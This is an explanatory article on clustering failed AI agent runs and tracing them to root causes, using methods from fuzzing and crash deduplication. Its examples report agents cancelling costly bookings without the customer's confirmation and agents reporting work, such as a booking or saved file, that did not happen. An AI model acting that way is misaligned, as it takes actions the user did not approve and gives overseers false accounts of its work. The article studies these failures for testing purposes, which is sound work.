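# Grouping AI agent failures and tracing them to root causes

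## Agent runs, failures and the search that produces them

An AI agent is a large language model with software that lets it act. It can search files, run code or change a booking, then look at the result and choose what to do next. Developers test agents by setting them tasks and checking the results. They have automated much of this work with programs that write the tests, run the agent and collect the failures. This automated search can return hundreds or thousands of failed runs. Many repeat the same problem, and some contain several problems. Researchers have therefore begun studying how to group agent failures and trace them to their causes, using older methods from software testing and computer system maintenance.

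### The parts of a run

The harness is the software around the model. It manages the model's input, carries out its tool calls and ends the run. A model in a new harness counts as a new agent in testing. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats any test of an agent as a test of the harness and model together. Some systems combine several agents that pass messages to one another. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the problems of agent systems into those inside one agent, such as faulty reasoning, planning or memory, and those between agents, such as poor communication or a failure to stop.

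A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from instruction to end. The transcript is the recorded sequence of the run's messages, actions and tool results. Many papers call it a trajectory or trace. A step is one action or message in the transcript, though papers define steps differently. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) counts the agent's reasoning, its proposed action, the action taken and the resulting observation as a single step. It reports that runs that fix problems in software projects often exceed 40 steps.

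*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests customer-service agents through their chat windows, describes a much shorter run. An airline customer asks the agent to list her reservations and cancel one. The agent lists three and asks which one she wants to cancel and why. She names one and says her plans have changed. The agent looks it up, finds that the rules allow a cancellation and asks whether to go ahead. She says yes, and the agent cancels the reservation and confirms it.

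A success check determines whether a run did what its task required. Here it might query the airline's database for the cancellation and confirm that the agent asked before cancelling. The agent's report is not enough, since an agent can report a booking that isn't in the database. Some checks are code, some are human judgments, and some give a second language model the transcript and written criteria, as Lin and colleagues did.

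In another of their tests, a customer asked the same airline agent to cancel a business-class round trip for two and gave a reason. She withdrew the request in her next message, but the agent had already cancelled the $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. This is a failure, a term the literature uses for either a whole run that did not meet its success check or one diagnosed error within such a run. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts diagnosed errors, so one bad run can add several failures to its total.

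A weakness is an underlying property of the agent system that produces failures, much as a bug (testers call it a fault) produces crashes in an ordinary program. The root cause of a failure is the condition that, if corrected, would have prevented it. A failure mode is a described pattern of error that several failures share.

Chance and faulty tests both complicate any count of failures. The same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs on a task will pass three runs in a row only about 42% of the time. Over forty runs, the task will add about ten failures to the total, quite possibly all from one weakness. The test may also be wrong. Anthropic describes tasks in a coding benchmark whose checks could require a script at a location the instructions never specified, and a flight-booking task that the model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding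 a loophole that served the customer better. Anthropic advises suspecting the task first when an agent fails it in every one of many runs.

### How a search works, and why it repeats itself

A fixed benchmark has a limited number of tasks that an agent can fail, while an automated search keeps creating new tests. The search starts from a few working examples, called seeds. It changes something, runs the agent, applies the success check and keeps what fails, then uses the results to choose the next change. The idea comes from fuzzing, in which a program feeds altered inputs to other software to make it fail.

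Some searches rewrite the task, while others keep the task and alter what the agent's tools return. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records real tool responses, then reruns the agent with one of 12 kinds of fault inserted. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 such scenarios, and the weakest passed 77. The agents mostly continued confidently with the wrong information rather than crashing. Other searches alter the agent's stored memory. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) changes the memory separately from the user's question, so that any difference in behaviour has only one possible source.

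If one request makes an agent fail, a slightly different request will probably make it fail too, and for the same reason. A search that keeps returning to requests that caused failures therefore collects many near-copies of the first failures it found.

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*. Their earlier tool, STELLAR, describes each request by features such as the type of venue, the minimum rating, the politeness of the wording and any missing words. It keeps a population of 20 requests, favours the ones that drew the worst responses, swaps features among them, alters a few at random and repeats the cycle for two hours. On a navigation assistant running GPT-5, STELLAR found an average of 209 failures, against 56 for random search, after near-identical requests were removed.

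The researchers then pooled the failures from every method and clustered them by text similarity. They drew samples of equal size from each method so that methods with more failures would not have an advantage. STELLAR's samples reached 81% of the clusters and those of random search reached 88%. The guided search's failures were therefore less varied at equal sample size, although all 209 together may well have reached more clusters than random search's 56. A version that also rewarded distance from earlier failures matched random search at 88%, but found only about 116 failures. The gap did not appear on one car-control system running GPT-4o, where STELLAR and random search both reached 99%.

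Searches designed to find varied failures still revisit ones they have already found. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) describes a search for environments in which a robot's control model fails. When the search stalls, it picks a region it has already explored and starts again from the worst environment found there. Its score counts only the worst environment in each region, so finding many similar ones does not raise it. Huang and colleagues also revisit failures, following each new kind with three related tasks to see whether the error recurs.

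Test generators produce duplicates even when they are not searching for failures. Lin and colleagues had a language model write up to 50 tests per agent, each targeting a point where the agent should check something before proceeding. With their method, which uses a map of the agent's observed behaviour, 5% to 19% of the tests duplicated another test's target, depending on the agent. When the generator used randomly chosen moments from past conversations instead, the share reached 43% for a telecoms agent. The true rates may be higher, because the model that compared the tests merged two only when they clearly described the same target.

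### FLARE: 61 failures in 16 applications

In *FLARE*, Hui, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a search over 16 small open-source applications, each a team of agents built with Microsoft's AutoGen framework for a task such as writing reports, analysing data or playing chess. One of them, ShortsMaker, produces short videos with a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. The director makes the video and should then end the session, but a setting in the application forbids any agent to speak twice in a row, so the director cannot end it and the run loops.

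FLARE first uses a language model to write a specification from the application's source code. The specification states what each agent should do, which tools it should call, which other agents it depends on and when the work should end. Human reviewers found errors in three of the 64 parts of these specifications. The model also lists the behaviours the system could show, including bad ones such as unproductive loops.

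Each seed consists of a task, the model settings and a starting order of agents. FLARE picks a seed and changes one agent's temperature (how random the model's output is), its model family, or both. Where the application lets agents speak in a free order, FLARE may also shuffle them. It never changes the wording of the task, because a new task would need a new definition of success. If the run shows behaviour that earlier runs had not, FLARE becomes more likely to choose that seed and that kind of change again; otherwise it becomes less likely to. This rewards new behaviour whether or not the run failed, which should restrain the drift towards copies. Finally, one language model compares the logs with the specification and reports violations, and a second model reviews the reports.

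| Kind of failure | Number | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Task execution | 25 | An agent told to analyse property listings in Rome used data for Milan |
| Tool use | 16 | An agent wrote a script that needed a non-existent software package |
| Ending the work | 11 | The stop condition did not trigger, or the limit on rounds was too low |
| Order of agents | 4 | An agent spoke before others whose output it needed |
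| Crash | 5 | The program itself broke down |

Three older testing tools, which Hui and colleagues adapted for comparison, found between two and six crashes each and none of the other kinds.

The 61 failures may stem from a smaller number of weaknesses. Hui and colleagues sort the 56 that were not crashes under 12 root causes, the largest of which, deviation from the prompt's instructions, accounts for 15. Several of the 12, such as "response omission", describe what went wrong more than what a developer could fix. The fault in ShortsMaker is a root cause in the stricter sense, because it is a single setting that could spoil any number of runs, and changing it would fix them all. The number of failures found also depends on the model behind FLARE. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini-3-Pro, the number of non-crash failures found in the same 16 applications rose from 56 to 67.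 They attribute the increase to the newer model's closer reading of the logs.

### Three separate jobs

Turning failed runs into a list of weaknesses takes three kinds of work. Deduplication removes repeat records of the same failure. Grouping by cause brings together failures that look different but share a weakness, and separates failures that look alike but have different causes. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a report may be missing because the agent couldn't do a difficult computation, or because it finished the computation but stopped before saving the file. Failure attribution identifies the step, agent or component responsible for the failure of a single run. This can be hard because the effects of an error often appear late. Huo and colleagues describe a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50.

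The airline agent's hasty cancellation shows how the jobs depend on one another. If a search had produced it forty times with different customers and flights, deduplication could reduce the forty records to one. Lin and colleagues also caught a retail agent cancelling a $360.55 order before it had asked for confirmation. The two agents ran on the same family of models, but with different policies and tools. Their failures belong together if the model tends to rush, but not if each agent's instructions are unclear in their own way. Deciding between these explanations requires examining both runs to find out why each agent acted without asking first.

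### Who needs the number

Someone repairing an agent needs to know how many separate repairs to make and where to begin. The number of failures doesn't show this, because forty failures may need one changed setting or forty unrelated corrections.

Comparing two agents requires a measure that doesn't depend on the tester, but a failure count depends on how the tester selects tasks. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a random selection of one fifth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, exposed about 27 failures of the agent GPT 5.2 Codex. When a language model selected the same number of tasks by picking those likely to be hard, they exposed 53. Adaptive search makes the comparison worse because it gives each agent a different sequence of tests.

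Some evidence suggests that cruder numbers are still informative. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which searches for questions that language models answer wrongly, reports that models with higher error rates also had more clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.864. If the same is true of agents, a failure rate might at least rank them in roughly the right order. But a model that makes more errors also has more failures to cluster, which could explain part of the correlation.

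The person who must decide when to stop testing has the hardest job. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough, so developers rely on lists of unusual cases and on failure thresholds that each project sets for itself. A rising failure count may mean that the search is finding new weaknesses or that it keeps finding the same one, a problem software testers also face when they count crashes. If the count stops rising, the agent may be sound or the search may be stuck. To decide, the tester needs to estimate how many weaknesses no run has yet exposed, and that estimate depends on which of the failures already found count as the same.

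## When two failures count as the same weakness

Software engineers distinguish a failure, which people can observe, from the fault behind it, which they have to infer. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until a particular input activates it.

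Suppose an agent's instructions don't include a step for reading the system's reply after saving a file. This omission is a fault that stays dormant as long as every save succeeds. When a save fails, the agent's record of its work lists a report that doesn't exist, which is an error. The failure occurs when the user looks for the report and finds an empty folder.

A tester can count failures directly, but not faults. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so someone has to decide where in the chain of causes to stop. Here one could blame the instructions, the model or the disk. Software engineers haven't agreed on what counts as a fault even in ordinary programs. *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults* (2012) cites a complaint that software faults have no particular definition, and argues that correctness is a property of the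 whole program and means more than an absence of faults.

### Four tests and six failures

Two failures can be the same in at least four ways. They can share a visible outcome, a mechanism, a trigger or a repair. For example, an agent might have six failed runs on a task that requires it to total some company records and save the result as a report file.

| Failed run | Visible outcome | Mechanism | Trigger | Repair |
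|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Totals invoices and never saves | No file | Stops before saving | Invoice task | Final check for the file |
| (b) Totals refunds and never saves | No file | Stops before saving | Refund task | Final check for the file |
| (c) Ignores the error when the system refuses the save | No file | Treats a failed save as done | Refused save | Final check for the file |
| (d) Saves figures based on an outdated policy | Wrong figures | Relies on an outdated source | Old policy among the records | Remove old policies |
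| (e) Reports success after the save times out | No file | Treats a failed save as done | Slow storage | Final check for the file |
| (f) Runs out of steps before saving | No file | Uses up its steps too early | Long task | Higher step limit |
| Number of groups | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Comparing outcomes is the easiest test, because anyone can do it by opening the folder. But it groups five of the runs together, even though forgetting to save and running out of steps have little in common.

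A mechanism is what the agent did wrong, described without the details of the task. The number of mechanisms depends on how general the descriptions are. "Ends without confirming that the file exists" would cover both the forgotten saves and the failed ones. Huang and colleagues define errors more narrowly. They would treat a forgotten spreadsheet export and a forgotten database export as one error, but they separate a failed save from a forgotten one because the two need different corrections.

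A trigger is the condition under which the mistake appears. All six runs have different triggers if invoices and refunds count as different conditions. Huang and colleagues would merge at least those two, because the triggers they use are general features of a task, such as a requirement to deliver a file. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) defines a fault as a minimal set of deviations from correct code and treats the conditions that activate it separately. By that definition, one fault can have any number of triggers, so counting triggers will usually overstate the number of weaknesses.

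The repair column is based on a check that the harness runs before the agent can finish. If the report file doesn't exist, the harness prompts the agent to save it. This fixes the two forgotten saves, and also the refused and timed-out saves if a second attempt or another folder works. It doesn't help with the outdated policy, because that run did produce a file, or with the run that has no steps left.

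In this example, the six triggers fall within four mechanisms, the mechanisms within three repairs, and the repairs within two outcomes. Groups don't always nest this way. If different teams maintain the agent's instructions for invoices and refunds, the two forgotten saves share a mechanism but may need separate repairs. A single trigger can also set off two mechanisms. After a refused save, the agent might carry on in one run and retry until it runs out of steps in another.

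### The case for counting repairs

Software testers already use a version of the repair test when they group crashes by the patch that stops them. The argument for the test is that a weakness is a property of an agent system that someone could correct, so two failures come from the same weakness if one correction prevents both, and from different weaknesses otherwise. The number of weaknesses is therefore the smallest number of corrections that prevents all the failures.

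For this argument, a correction has to change the agent system. *CausalFlow* (2026) instead presents a method that repairs a failed run by changing individual steps and re-executing what follows. Adding the missing save to run (a) would preserve that report, but the agent would be just as likely to leave the next one unsaved.

A fix must also not break anything that already worked. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) calls part of a program a fault if some replacement for it would make the program strictly more correct. For programs without randomness, this means the new version correctly handles every input the old one did, and at least one more.

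The fix must also be small. Swapping the model for a much stronger one might fix all six runs, but few people would conclude that the agent had only one weakness. Diallo and colleagues point out that any definition of a fault assumes a unit of some size, which in ordinary code is often a single statement. For an agent, the unit might be one instruction, one setting or one check, and choosing a larger unit gives fewer weaknesses.

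Even with these limits, the premise that failures with a shared correction share a weakness is hard to defend. The final check rescues both an agent that forgets to save and an agent that ignores error messages, which look like two faults. The second agent still ignores error messages after the repair, so if its next job is to send the report by email, the old fault can cause a new failure that no check on files will catch. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the check is fault tolerance, which avoids failures while the faults remain, and not fault removal. A defender of the repair test could count only corrections that remove the fault. The forgotten saves and the ignored errors would then need separate corrections, and the count would rise from three to four, the same as when grouping by mechanism.

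A change can also stop a failure without fixing its cause. *FLIMs* (2025) examines a technique for locating faults in ordinary programs by making small changes to the code and seeing how the test results change. Some changes make a failing test pass by routing the program around the fault, and others by adding a second error that cancels out the first. The technique then points to the wrong place. Similarly, if the report-writing agent's harness created a blank report at the start of every run, all five runs with a missing file would pass the final check, but the user would only have a blank report.

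Different corrections can also fix the same weakness. Diallo and colleagues describe a program that should add up items 1 to N of a list but adds items 0 to N−1 instead. A programmer can shift the range of positions that the program steps through, or keep the range and make the program read the item one place further along. Either change alone fixes the program, but making both breaks it again. By their definition, the program has two faults, so its fault density is two. Its fault depth, the smallest number of corrections that would make it right, is one.

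A failure can also fit in two groups when more than one correction would fix it. Suppose one setting controls both how long the agent waits for storage and how many steps it may take. Raising it would fix both the timed-out save (e) and the run that ran out of steps (f). The timed-out save then shares one correction with the forgotten saves and another with the run that ran out of steps, but no single correction fixes both the forgotten saves and that run. Fixing all the failures still takes at least three corrections, but the failures no longer divide into three separate groups.

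So the argument's conclusion is too broad. The argument shows only how many corrections a particular developer needs, given the changes available and the size of change that counts as one correction. That number is useful, but two developers working on the same agent could arrive at different numbers.

### What a weakness is in a learned model

Corrections are easiest to count when a system has parts that someone can change separately, as an agent's harness and instructions do. But the behaviour of the agent's language model comes from a huge set of numbers adjusted in training, and no single line in it makes the agent forget the report.

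Researchers have located the fault in a learned model in different places. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) defines a machine-learning bug as the difference between the existing and required behaviour of a machine-learning component. In the older vocabulary, that difference is closer to a failure than to a fault, so a count of such bugs could be another count of failures. *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software* (Nakajima, 2019) proposes that faults in the program that trains a model show up as distortions in the model. The fault is then in code again, but a developer who builds an agent on someone else's model can't access that code. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) notes that many experts would call misclassification and randomness features of machine learning rather than bugs.

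Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tried a form of the repair test on image classifiers. They grouped misclassified images by similarity and treated each group as a fault. To check this, they took the ten largest groups for each of two networks. For each group, they retrained the network on its original training images plus 85% of the group's images, then tested it on the remaining 15%, all of which the original network had misclassified. After retraining, an average of 67% of these test images were classified correctly for one network and 69% for the other.

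Accuracy on images in the other groups also rose, to an average of 28% for one network and 30% for the other. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that fixing one fault may partly fix related ones. But these averages were similar whichever group was used for retraining, ranging from 27% to 29% for the first network and from 28% to 31% for the second. This suggests that much of the improvement came from retraining itself, which changes many of a model's decisions at once. Retraining the networks without adding images would show how much of the improvement came from this effect.

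The groups seem to capture something real, since retraining helped the target group far more than the rest. But the boundaries between groups are not sharp, because retraining aimed at one group left about a third of it unfixed and fixed more than a quarter of the images outside it. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, still use such groups to estimate the number of faults, because they consider a plain count of misclassified images highly misleading.

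For the model inside an agent, it may be more workable to define a weakness as a tendency to make a certain mistake under a certain condition. Huang and colleagues explain each failure in a way that fits this definition, recording the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it occurs, the condition that triggers it and an action that would correct it. A tester can then group failures separately by mechanism, trigger or repair, and can check for the tendency by giving the agent new tasks with the same condition.

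The same tendency can be described narrowly or broadly. "Forgets to save reports" and "forgets the last step of a task" may both be true of the same model. More tests can show what else the model forgets, but someone still has to decide whether forgotten reports and forgotten emails count as one weakness or two.

### Failures with several causes

Avižienis and colleagues observe that system failures often involve several faults at once. Suppose that when the agent forgot to save the invoice report, the folder was also locked, so any attempt to save it would have failed. Fixing only one of these faults would still leave the report missing. If a root cause is a condition whose correction would have prevented the failure, then neither fault is a root cause.

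When no single correction prevents a failure, the best solution is to apply the definition to sets of conditions. The tester looks for the smallest set of corrections that together prevent the failure, and records the failure under every weakness in that set. If the set contains two weaknesses, the failure is counted under both, so the group sizes add up to more than the number of failures. The tester may find only one of the two at first. *A novel failure indexing approach with run-time values of program variables* (2023) describes how one fault can defeat attempts to locate another.

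The timed-out save (e) poses the opposite problem, because it has two root causes. The storage was slow, and the agent didn't check whether the save had worked. Correcting either would have prevented the failure. Avižienis and colleagues deal with such cases by drawing a boundary around the system. If the system is the agent alone, slow storage is an external fault, which can do harm only because of an internal fault that they call a vulnerability. For a developer who controls only the agent, the weakness is the missing check, and the failure belongs with the refused save. A company that runs both the agent and the storage could reasonably record two weaknesses.

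Two faults that cause harm only in combination produce exactly the same failures. *Data Mining-Based Techniques for Software Fault Localization* (2025) sorts pairs of faults by whether the sets of failed tests that expose them are identical, nested, overlapping or separate. If the sets are identical, failed runs can't distinguish the faults. Successful runs sometimes can, because one fault may be present in many more of them. For example, an agent may skip a check on every run, while its storage is rarely slow. A finding that two sets are identical is always provisional, because a further test may expose one fault without the other. Once a test has done that, more tests can't make the sets identical.

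### Failures that come and go

Ordinary software, like agents, can fail in only some repeats of the same test. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault elusive when testers can't reliably trigger it, and they consider most of the faults left in large, complex software elusive.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 536 failed runs on web tasks from three systems of cooperating agents and reran each task three times, with the model's temperature set to zero. A rerun reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, and all three reruns did so in only 41% of cases. Only 7% of the tasks passed within three fresh attempts, so most of the other reruns must have failed in a different way. Repeated runs of a single task can therefore expose more than one weakness. Successes were also unstable, as 39 of 54 tasks that had succeeded failed at least once in three reruns.

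It is easy to credit a repair that did nothing, because an agent that only sometimes forgets to save may pass several runs in a row by chance. A run can also pass without solving the problem that caused the original failure. One task used by Luan and colleagues asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run couldn't find the weather records. A plain rerun didn't find them either, but it gave the accepted answer of 30% and acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns.

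A fair test of a repair compares it with a plain retry. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports a comparison in which each flagged run restarted from the same point with different kinds of help. Telling the agent which check had failed worked better than a plain retry. Sending the faulty step to a calculator was not clearly better than retrying, even though it should have fixed the most common arithmetic failure.

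Some testers don't count failures they can't reproduce reliably. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models find software bugs, counts a crash only if all three executions produce it, and labels the others flaky. The same rule would discard more than half of the agent failures that Luan and colleagues reran. For agents, it makes more sense to record how often each failure recurs and to judge a repair by how much it lowers that rate.

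### Which test suits which purpose

Grouping failures by outcome is the right way to describe harm. A customer who doesn't get a report is harmed the same way whether the agent forgot to save it or ran out of steps. People can also agree on the outcome when they disagree about the cause.

Grouping failures by trigger suits whoever maintains the tests. After fixing the forgotten saves, a developer should still run both the invoice task and the refund task, because the fix may work for only one. Until then, the triggers show which jobs not to give the agent.

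Grouping failures by repair is useful for planning work. *A novel failure indexing approach with run-time values of program variables* describes how developers sort failures by the fault behind them so they can work on several faults in parallel. The six failed runs would give a team three jobs to share out. But nobody knows for certain which failures share a repair until someone has made and tested it, so the groups will change as the work proceeds.

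Mechanism is better for comparing agents, because agents with different harnesses may need different repairs for the same mistake. It is also the most promising basis for deciding when to stop testing. If testers grouped failures by outcome, a search of the report-writing agent would look finished once it had found one missing file and one wrong one. If they grouped by trigger, the search might never look finished, since every new type of document could count as a new trigger. A list of mechanisms grows more slowly than a list of triggers and has some chance of levelling off. But its length depends on how specifically the tester describes each mechanism, so two counts are comparable only if the testers were equally specific.

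## How software testers remove duplicate crashes

Fuzzing feeds a program altered inputs to make it fail, and it often produces thousands of crashes. Many come from the same bug, so testers try to discard the duplicates before anyone has to examine them.

Most software testers identify duplicate crashes by computing a signature, or short description, for each crash. They count crashes with the same signature as one. The two common kinds of signature are based on either the functions that were running at the time of the crash or the path the program took to get there.

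### Stack hashes and coverage profiles

When a program crashes, it is usually partway through several functions, each of which called the next. The list of these unfinished functions is the call stack, and each entry is a frame. A stack hash converts the most recent N frames into a short code that a computer can compare quickly. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reports that testers often choose an N between 3 and 5.

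Klees and colleagues show why N is hard to choose with an example much like this one. A program prints invoices, refunds and letters. Invoices and refunds go through a function called "format", which has a bug that corrupts the text. Letters go through "trim", which has a different bug with the same effect. Both functions pass the text to "prepare", which passes it to "output", where the program crashes.

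| Crash | Call stack, most recent function first | Faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | output, prepare, format, invoice | format |
| 2 | output, prepare, format, refund | format |
| 3 | output, prepare, trim, letter | trim |

With N = 2, all three crashes have the same signature, and the tester misses a bug. With N = 3, the tester correctly counts two bugs. With N = 4, the invoice and refund crashes get different signatures, so the tester counts three bugs.

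For some bugs, no value of N puts all the crashes in one group. *Igor* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a bug in the programming language PHP that leaves a pointer holding an illegal address. PHP then crashes in one of two functions, depending on one field in the input, so even the top frames differ.

A coverage profile records which jumps the program made between blocks of its code. The popular fuzzer AFL treats a crash as unique if its run includes a jump that no earlier crashing run made, or lacks a jump that every earlier crashing run made. This rule can easily count one bug more than once. For example, if a program handles inputs beginning with "a" separately and then runs the same faulty function on every input, AFL can report two unique crashes for one bug.

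### Nine bugs behind 57,044 unique crashes

To measure these errors, Klees and colleagues had to know which crashes shared a bug. They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool that makes names in compiled C++ programs readable, using AFL and a variant called AFLFast, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. Developers had since spent years fixing the tool, so the researchers built 812 successive versions and ran every input on each. When an input stopped crashing, they attributed its crash to the bug fixed by the change in that version.

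A change can also stop a crash by accident, for example by moving data around in memory. The researchers therefore compiled each version with sanitizers, checks that report memory errors even when the program keeps running. They also read every change that stopped a crash to see whether it contained more than one fix, and split one large batch into five.

The researchers ended up with nine bugs, for which AFL's coverage rule had counted 57,044 unique crashes, or more than 6,300 per bug. Stack hashes with N = 3 gave 595 groups, or 66 per bug. The coverage figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because AFL applied its rule to each 24-hour run separately and the researchers then pooled the runs. But a bug with 500 unique crashes in a single run would still have had about 46 stack hashes.

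Stack hashes also merged different bugs. About 16% of the hashes matched crashes from more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both shared their hashes with other bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per hash could have missed that bug.

The choice between counting unique crashes and counting bugs even affected which fuzzer looked better. AFLFast found far more unique crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰) but only slightly more bugs, and the difference in bugs was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

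These results come from one program, but a wider test found similar overcounting. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on more than 300,000 crashes from 14 programs with 50 known bugs. Stack hashing produced 121 groups for a program with one bug and 825 for a program with eight. But it rarely mixed crashes from different bugs. On average, 98% of a program's crashes were in a group where their own bug was the most common.

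### Grouping crashes by the change that stops them

Klees and colleagues could use patches because developers had already fixed the bugs, but a tester with new crashes has no patches yet. *Semantic Crash Bucketing* (van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues, 2018) instead generates temporary patches that only have to stop the crash. This automates the repair test for whether two failures are the same.

Many crashes happen when a program tries to use a null pointer, which points to nothing. The tool finds the null variable and, just before the point of the crash, inserts a check that ends the program safely. It then groups all the crashes that this check prevents. In the database SQLite, one such crash began with an error that the program had ignored much earlier. The developers' patch handled that error. The tool's temporary patch only guarded the place where the program crashed, but it caught the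 same crashes. For bugs that write past the end of a block of memory, the tool limits the suspected copying operation to one byte.

Van Tonder and colleagues tested the method on 21 bugs in six projects. For 19 of them, the temporary patches grouped the crashes exactly as the real fixes did. For the other two, both in SQLite, the temporary patches missed seven crashes. Across the 21 bugs, AFL's own method left 754 duplicates, while the temporary patches left one. The researchers created most of these crashes by altering an input already known to trigger each bug, so ordinary fuzzing would probably produce fewer duplicates.

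The method depends on narrow patches. Van Tonder and colleagues point out that a patch that exits the program at its first line would stop every crash and put all the bugs in one group. Where a sensible patch is placed can also change the number of groups. If a null variable causes crashes on two branches of the code, one check before the branches gives one group, and a check on each branch gives two.

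In *PatchIsland*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) use language models to write full patches. Their system entered the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. It reruns each new crash with the existing patches and discards the crash if any patch prevents it. This reduced 99 crashing inputs to 27 patches.

But the competition's judges accepted only 31 of the 42 patches the system submitted. Some patches stop a crash by removing the function where it happens, and if the project has few tests, they may not catch the damage. Kim and colleagues also warn of a "superman patch" that fixes several problems at once. Either kind of patch can make the system discard a crash caused by a bug that nobody has examined yet.

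### Igor: shorten each run, then cluster

Fuzzers favour inputs that reach new code, so two inputs that trigger the same bug may mostly run code unrelated to it. Jiang and colleagues built Igor to remove the unrelated code from these runs. It alters a crashing input and keeps the changes that make the program run less code but still crash in the same place. After about 15 minutes per input, Igor records which block of code followed which in each shortened run. It then clusters the runs by how similar these records are, trying between 2 and 16 clusters and choosing the number that separates the runs best.

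In one test on an image tool with four bugs, shortening the runs reduced the number of clusters from nine to four. Across ten programs, Igor sorted a sample of about 5,500 crashes from 39 bugs into 48 clusters.

Herter and colleagues had less success with Igor. They scored each method on how well it kept different bugs apart and the crashes of each bug together. Igor averaged 72 out of 100 and stack hashing 76. Their own tool, GPTrace, which compares the text of crash reports, averaged 94. These scores can be misleading when one bug causes most of the crashes. In the program with eight bugs, one bug caused about 79% of the crashes, so a single group containing every crash scored 74, while GPTrace's 22 groups scored 68.

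Igor's results also raised doubts about using patches as the correct answer. Igor grouped together crashes from three officially separate vulnerabilities in font software. Developers had made the same mistake in six similar functions. They corrected five in one patch and the sixth ten days later, then needed a third patch because the first had been incomplete. Jiang and colleagues argue that all three patches addressed one bug. In another case, Igor separated crashes that developers had recorded as one vulnerability, and closer inspection revealed two.

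### Duplicates among Linux kernel reports

Signatures still leave many duplicates in everyday use. Google's Syzbot continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel and files crashes under one title if they share a type of error and a function. *An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) collected 3.24 million crash reports that Syzbot had grouped under 2,526 titles, all for bugs that developers had since fixed. It matched the titles to patches and found that 1,191 of the titles (47.1%) shared a bug with at least one other title.

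Those 1,191 titles covered 351 bugs, so 840 were duplicates. The full set contained 1,686 bugs, so counting titles overstated the number of bugs by about 50%. Most of the duplicated bugs had only two titles, but one had 45.

Five kernel experts spent about 2,400 hours investigating a sample of these bugs and reproduced 109 of them. Different inputs contributed to duplicate crashes for about half, usually by reaching the faulty code along different paths. The timing of parallel tasks and memory layout each affected about 17%, and in those cases the same input could produce different kinds of crash. Differences between kernel versions, sanitizer settings and compiler behaviour accounted for most of the rest.

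The duplicates wasted developers' effort. In about 17% of the duplicated groups whose maintainers the researchers could identify, entirely different people had handled each title. Some developers also wrote incomplete patches because they had seen only some of a bug's effects.

Mu and colleagues were less concerned about different bugs sharing a title, because Syzbot keeps fuzzing after each fix. If a second bug remains, the same title will appear again and developers will know there is more to fix. This works only if fuzzing continues and can still trigger the second bug.

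### Bugs found by language models

Some systems that use language models to find bugs in ordinary programs still rely on crash signatures. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* builds its signatures from the type of error and up to three function names. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a system that first compares the exact line where each crash occurred. If the lines differ, three language models read both crash reports, and the system treats the crashes as duplicates if at least two of the models classify them that way.

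Many bugs never cause a crash. *PROBE* (2026) compares written bug reports from coding agents using six measures of similarity, such as whether two reports mention overlapping lines of code. Pairs that pass this filter go to a language model, which decides whether they match. In one test, the filter kept 472 of 474 duplicate pairs, but the final count still depends on the model's judgment and instructions. When *PROBE* merges bugs in its reference list, it uses a stricter prompt that requires a shared root cause.

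A system can also remove duplicates before investigating them. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes AFuzz, which gives language-model agents an old bug report to start from. The agents work out what caused the bug, look for places where the same mistake could occur, and write test programs to check. In about a month on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, AFuzz found 40 bugs, three of which turned out to be duplicates.

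Seeds with similar causes led AFuzz to investigate the same ideas repeatedly. Park and Yun therefore have it record every location and suspected bug it examines. If a new proposal is within 20 lines of an earlier one in the same file, a small language model compares the two explanations. In one example, two proposals reached the same undersized counter through different parts of V8's compiler. AFuzz rejected the second because both would expose the same bug.

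The share of proposals that passed this check depended on the order of the seeds.

| Order of seeds | Passed, $1,000 budget | Passed, 100 seeds | Bugs found, $1,000 budget | Bugs found, 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most varied causes first | 99% | 94% | 2 | 3 |
| Random | 90% | 91% | 2 | 6 |
| Newest first | 83% | 80% | 1 | 2 |

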